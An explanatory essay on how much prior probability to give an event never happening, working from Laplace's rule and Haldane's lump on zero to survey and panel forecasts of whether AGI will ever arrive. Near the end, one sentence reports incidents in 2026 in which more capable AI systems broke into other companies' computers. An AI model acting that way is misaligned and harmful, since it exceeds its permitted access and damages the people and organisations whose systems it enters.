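The oldest default for this kind of problem is Laplace's rule of succession. Divide the wait into trials, such as years. In each trial the event has the same unknown chance x, and x has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The probability that n trials pass without the event is the average of (1 − x)ⁿ:

∫ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 1)

Under the rule of succession, the chance of no event in n trials is 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero as n grows, so the rule gives "never" a probability of exactly zero. In cure-model terms, p = 0 and S_u(n) is that same 1/(n + 1). Updating leaves a probability of zero at zero, so no wait can change it. After n trials without the event, the chance of z more without it is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated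 in 1847 that after 100 uniform cases the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being the same. De Morgan thought this result contradicted everyone's intuitions but was correct for someone with no other knowledge. He argued that real people usually know more, and that the rule gives only a minimum.

The uniform prior also makes a strong assumption about timing, because it gives the event an even chance of happening in the first trial, however long a trial is. Muehlhauser and Salamon used a similar toy model for the arrival of artificial intelligence in their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion*, with an imaginary coin toss each year since 1956. They concluded that 56 years without AI was strong evidence against coins that come up "AI" in most years, but barely changed how probable an expected wait of 200 years was relative to one of two million years. They added that the length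 of a trial matters little.

The length of a trial does not affect their conclusion, but it does matter once "never" is a possibility. Suppose the prior probability that the event never happens is 0.10 and, if it can happen, its chance per trial has a uniform prior. After 56 years without an event, the probability of "never" is 0.86 with yearly trials, 0.99 with monthly trials, and about 0.4 with ten-year trials.

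### A lump of probability on never

The remedy for the missing "never" came from an objection to how probability theory treated scientific laws. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered a population of N things in which every possible number with some property, from 0 to N, is equally likely beforehand. He showed that if all m things in a sample have the property, the probability that all N have it is only (m + 1)/(N + 1). A general law could therefore become highly probable only after nearly every case had been checked. Jeffreys later called this result "preposterous", because we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples.

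Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed giving the general law a prior probability that does not shrink as the population grows. For a one-off event, the general law is that no trial will ever produce it, and p is the prior probability of that law.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote down the resulting formula in 1932. If k is the lump on x = 0 and f(x) is the density for the other values of x, with total mass 1 − k, the probability of x = 0 after n trials without the event is

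k / [k + ∫ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx]

The integral equals (1 − k) times the chance of n event-free trials if x isn't zero, so this is the same update as in the cure model. With a uniform density, the posterior probability that x is zero is (n + 1)k/(nk + 1). If k is 0.10, this probability reaches 0.50 after eight event-free trials, because by Laplace's rule the chance of eight such trials if x isn't zero is S_u(8) = 1/9.

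The lump makes a large difference to predictions. After ten trials without the event, Laplace's rule gives an even chance that the next 11 will also pass without it. With half of the prior probability on "never", the chance is 23/24, or about 0.96. Wagenmakers and colleagues also apply the formula to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception. Laplace's rule still gives the conjecture a probability of zero, while with a lump of one half the chance that it is false is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸.

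### Objections to the lump

Haldane showed that the probability of x = 0 goes to 1 as n grows, "however small be the value of k". Over a finite wait, though, that probability depends on both the size of the lump and the beliefs about timing. Wagenmakers and colleagues generalise the uniform density to a beta distribution with a parameter α. For waiting times, this gives S_u(n) = α/(n + α), so α is the number of trials within which the event has an even chance of happening, if it ever will. The table gives the probability that the event will never happen, after 50 trials without it.

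| Lump on never | α = 1 (Laplace's uniform prior) | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Jeffreys conventionally put half of the probability on the law when nothing favoured either side. For a one-off event, both that choice and Laplace's α = 1 are strong assumptions, so neither works as a neutral default.

Another objection applies to putting the lump of probability on x = 0. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that if x is a long-run frequency, x = 0 doesn't imply that the event never happens. A sequence with a few early events and none afterwards also has a long-run frequency of zero. The problem is worse for an event that can happen only once, because its long-run frequency is zero whether it happens or not. The cure model avoids this by putting the lump on an infinite waiting time, which means that the event never happens.

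There may also be no reason to treat "never" as a special case. Robert defends testing an exact value when somebody had a reason to single it out before seeing the data. The desk and bus examples have such a reason, since the assistant sometimes puts letters elsewhere and some routes stop running at night. In medicine, the reason might be that surgery removed every tumour cell. Without a reason of this kind, such as a physical law that might make the event impossible, a lump of prior probability on "never" may just be a way of saying that the event could take a very long time.

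Swapping "never" for "not within a million years" would make little difference to the update, though, because the two predict the same thing about any wait that people can observe. The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox likewise doesn't depend on giving an exact value its own probability, as Wagenmakers and Ly (2022) show in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that spreading that probability over a small interval has no material effect.

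The lump matters more the further ahead one looks. After 50 trials without the event, with α = 50, the chance that the next 50 trials also pass without it is 0.67 with no lump and 0.73 with a lump of 0.10. For the next 10,000 trials, the chances are 0.01 and 0.19, and nearly all of the 0.19 comes from the lump.

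## What do elicited forecasts say about AGI never arriving?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters disagree about the exact definition, but most treat its arrival as a single event that hasn't happened yet, so each has a never-probability p. Researchers have collected thousands of forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but they have seldom asked directly about the chance that it never will, and their methods of combining forecasts tend to remove that possibility.

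### A survey with a box for "never"

The clearest exception is a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its 170 respondents included conference participants and some of the most cited authors in the field. They estimated by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

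Someone who ticks the box for 90% thinks the chance that AGI has arrived will stay below 90% however long we wait, so their p is above 0.10.

| Probability asked about | People who ticked "never" | What the tick implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | p above 0.90 |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | p above 0.50 |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | p above 0.10 |

If everyone answered consistently, 142 of the 170 respondents put at most a 0.10 probability on AGI never arriving, and the average across all 170 was between 0.04 and 0.18.

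Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median year for a 90% chance, 2075, describes only the people who named a year. If we count the 28 "never" answers as later than any named year, the median moves later, to about the 60th percentile of the named years.

The wording of a question changes how many people choose "never". In the same questionnaire, 17.8% of respondents agreed that "no method will ever contribute" to such a machine, but only 1.2% chose "never" when asked by what year there would be a 10% chance of one existing. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 50 of 123 people (41%) said that machines would never be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. That ability is a much higher bar than doing most jobs as well as a typical worker, and the audience was also different.

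### Curves that always reach 100%

The research organisation AI Impacts has run the largest surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Half the respondents gave probabilities for three fixed dates, and the other half gave dates for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%.

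Each person therefore supplied three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution puts all its probability on finite waiting times, so every fitted curve approaches 100%. This sets p to zero for every respondent, whatever they believe. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey with a median year of 2060, used the same method.

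The 2023 answers about occupations show how much this can matter. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median answers to the fixed-date version were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 94 years fits these well, giving 0.5%, 2% and 10%. It also implies a 50% chance of full automation within about 158 years and a 90% chance within about 366.

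Another person might think there is an 85% chance that full automation will never happen, but that if it does happen, it will take about 44 years on average. If the wait follows a gamma distribution with shape 3, this person's answers would be 0.5%, 2.4% and 10%. These are nearly the same as the previous answers, so the fitting procedure would also treat this person as certain that full automation will happen.

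In the version that asked for dates, the mean answer for a 10% chance of full automation was about 508,000 years, and the median was 40 years. A few respondents must have typed enormous values into the text fields, possibly to mean "never".

Adamczewski also found that the gamma curve fits some people badly in the tails, where doubts about arrival would show. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, whereas the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, the average forecast barely changed. But these curves are also distributions over years, with no separate probability for "never", so this test can't show how the average would change if they included one.

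For occupations, Adamczewski found that the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one cluster near zero and another near 100%. Even for 2500, when most of the fitted curves were close to 100%, a sizeable group remained far below. The average curve for occupations reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843, compared with 2047 and 2110 for tasks. The dates several centuries away come almost entirely from the fitted formula, since nobody in the fixed-date version answered about dates more than 50 years ahead.

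AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the results for 1,580 respondents. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2042 for all tasks and in 2098 for all occupations. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. His code can fit either kind of curve, and both spread all of the probability over future years, leaving none for the event never happening.

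The 56-year gap between the median forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. If a change of wording can move the median by half a century, the answers are a poor guide to a possibility as remote as AGI never arriving.

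### Beyond the last date on the scale

Forecasters on the website Metaculus answer date questions by spreading probability over a range of dates. If the range has an open upper end, they can also put some probability beyond it. That probability covers both later dates and "never", because the question resolves the same way in either case. If the range ended in 2200, someone who expected AGI in 2250 and someone who thought it impossible could enter the same forecast.

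The probability beyond the upper bound also depends on what the question counts as AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Metaculus definition includes robotics, which is lagging behind. A forecaster might expect systems that can do most remote jobs long before the question resolves. But the definition leaves out long-horizon planning and new scientific insight, so a system might also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The review adds that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

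We can learn little about p from an early median date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, from people who chose to take its survey. A November 2026 update by the same group, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If someone's median date is 2030, we can conclude only that their probability of AGI never arriving is at most 0.5. They could give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance of never arriving.

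### An 80% chance by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closer to a direct question. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happened.

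The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The median year, if it happened, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2047.

We can read the experts' figures as a single distribution by multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. If there is no AGI by 2050, the chance of none by 2100 is 0.20/0.60, or one in three.

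The probability p that AGI never arrives is between 0 and 0.20. Every value in that range gives the same forecast for the years up to 2100, just as many cured shares fit the same survival curve up to the end of follow-up. Each entry in the table is p divided by the probability of no AGI by that date, using the update formula from the previous section.

| Never-probability in 2026 | If no AGI by 2050 | If no AGI by 2065 | If no AGI by 2100 |
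|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |

This calculation is only an approximation, because it combines the median of one set of answers with the median of another. The expert in the middle on the first question may not be in the middle on the second. Suppose that a panel has three experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI by 2100 | Median year, if by 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if by 2100 | Chance of none by 2100, if none by 2050 |
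|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2050 | 50% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 2035 | 90% | 71% |
| C | 30% | 2075 | 10% | 72% |

The medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real panel. Combining them gives a one-in-three chance of no AGI by 2100 if there is none by 2050. But none of the three experts gives a figure close to that, and averaging their forecasts gives 54%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecast each accounted for about half of the variation across the panel's questions. With that much disagreement, the one-in-three figure may not match any actual expert's forecast.

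### What "not by 2100" mixes together

The 20% chance of no agreed AGI by 2100 covers several different outcomes. The table compares it with Müller and Bostrom's "never" box.

| Outcome | Part of the institute's 20%? | Part of Müller and Bostrom's "never"? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives after 2100 | Yes | No, unless it arrives after 5000 |
| AGI is impossible | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophe or a lasting halt prevents it | Yes | Mostly not |
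| AGI exists, but most of the panel doesn't agree that it does | Yes | No, since there was no panel |

The third row differs because Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts gave the same instruction for its question about tasks but not for the one about occupations. The institute's post mentions no such assumption. A forecaster who is certain that AGI is possible but sees a 15% chance of a war or a permanent ban stopping it could report a p of zero in a survey with this assumption and 0.15 in one without it.

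A late arrival could account for nearly all of the 20%. Very few people say that AGI is impossible when asked directly. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 3.9% of them, or four people, said that AGI could not be achieved. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and the four may have defined AGI differently from the institute.

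A halt to AI development counts as "never" only if it is permanent, since a long pause just delays AGI. Support for slowing down has grown. Playtech reports that nearly four in ten of the Cybernews respondents wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. A September 2026 *Bloomberg* article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff he was open to one. Neither proposed a permanent halt. A catastrophe can prevent AGI only if it happens first. Portfolio reports that the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts round saw a 10% chance of future AI progress causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That figure can't be added to the probability that AGI never arrives, because much of it probably concerns AI that has already passed the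 AGI threshold.

The definition of AGI may matter more than any of these. Of the Cybernews respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for. The institute's panel had to consider every mainly non-physical occupation, top-tenth performance and a limit on cost. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the beginning of the AGI era. For anyone who accepts that, p is zero because the event has happened, while someone who uses the institute's definition can agree on all of Astra's abilities and still have a p of 0.1.

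Leaving the decision to a panel adds another complication, because a panelist might be sure that AGI will exist by 2100 but expect the others to keep arguing about it. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an error involving this kind of question in an earlier wave led the institute to revise its report. A footnote in the June 2026 post also describes AGI differently from the main text, as a system that outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks is looser than 90% of the tasks in every occupation.

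A forecaster might divide the 20 points into 10 for late arrival, 2 for impossibility, 4 for catastrophe or a permanent halt, and 4 for a panel that can't agree, which gives a never-probability of 0.06. Another forecaster, equally consistent with the published 20%, could put 1 point on late arrival and 15 on a permanent halt, which gives a never-probability of at least 0.15.

### Davidson's prior and the possibility that AGI is impossible

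Survey respondents choose p implicitly. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) made the choice explicit. He set aside how close current AI seemed to be and asked what someone should expect if they knew little more than when the research began and how often ambitious projects of this kind succeed.

He starts from a generalised form of Laplace's rule. He divides the time since AI research began in 1956 into trials and chooses a first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial would have succeeded. The simplest version has one trial per year. He also considers trials based on the amount of research or computing, so that more trials occur each year as the field grows.

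Laplace's even chance on the first trial would be absurd for the first year of AI research, so Davidson considers much lower values, such as 1 in 300. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of n event-free years is

299/(299 + n)

Like Laplace's rule, this assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving, so the possibility that AGI is impossible needs its own prior probability, the lump described in the previous section.

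The table shows the effect of different starting weights in the yearly version, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 years without AGI (1956 to 2025).

| Weight on "impossible" in 1956 | Weight at the start of 2026 | AGI by the end of 2035 | AGI by the end of 2100 | AGI ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.3% | 15% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 2.0% | 13% | 76% |
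| 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.2% | 8% | 45% |

Putting a weight of 0.20 on impossibility instead of 0 changes the forecast for the next ten years by less than a percentage point. The forecast for 2100 depends much more on the first-trial probability than on this weight. With no weight on impossibility, it is 7% if the first-trial probability is 1/1,000 and 31% if it is 1/100. In the long run, the forecast depends almost entirely on the weight on impossibility.

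These figures are much lower than the panel's 80% because the calculation uses only one fact about AI since 1956, that AGI has not arrived. Seventy years without AGI raise a prior weight of 0.10 on its never arriving to only 0.12. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight rises to 0.16, because so long a wait is then a little less likely if AGI is going to arrive.

### What the data can add

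In a medical study with short follow-up, the posterior for the cured share largely reflects the prior. The problem is worse for AGI because there is one case, no event, and each forecaster directly supplies p, the probability that AGI never arrives. Suppose two people accept the institute's figures up to 2100, but one has a p of 0.02 and the other 0.15. Both then give a probability of 0.8 to AGI not arriving by 2039. If it hasn't arrived by then, they divide p by 0.8 and get 0.025 and 0.19, so they disagree slightly more than they did 13 years earlier.

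Short-term forecasts also give little evidence about whether AGI will ever arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the year's progress about equally well. If a year of results barely helps distinguish arrival in 2029 from arrival in 2045, it is unlikely to help distinguish arrival in 2150 from no arrival at all.

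The main objection is that the time elapsed without AGI is not the only evidence. A doctor who can see a tumour shrinking knows more than one who knows only that the patient has not relapsed, and AI researchers can also see much more than the absence of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that AI models exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations on a hard programming benchmark. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The research group METR added a model at 3.1 hours to its chart while the survey was still open.

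Evidence like this could move p far more than the passage of time without AGI does. If the observed progress is five times as probable in a world where AGI eventually arrives as in one where it never does, the odds of "never" fall by a factor of five, and a p of 0.10 drops to about 0.02.

The difficulty is that nobody has measured the factor of five. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought that current methods were enough. Someone who doubts that the breakthrough will ever come might expect the same rapid benchmark gains whether or not it does, so for them the factor is close to 1 and the gains are almost no evidence about p. Someone who expects current methods to level off if AGI is out of reach should treat each year of continued gains as evidence that it is within reach.

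Progress can also make it less plausible that AGI is impossible while making a permanent halt more likely. The calls to slow down in 2026, for example, followed incidents in which more capable systems had broken into other companies' computers. A forecaster could reasonably cut the chance of impossibility from 4% to 1% and raise the chance of a permanent halt from 2% to 5%, leaving p at 0.06.

Arguments about feasibility are probably stronger evidence than benchmark results on whether AGI is impossible. Human brains are physical objects that do general intellectual work on little power, so no law of nature can rule out such a system. This is a good reason to put a low probability on impossibility in principle, and it doesn't depend on any waiting time. It is a weaker reason to expect that engineers will build a machine that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every office job for at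 most five times the wage, the outcome the institute's panel had to judge.
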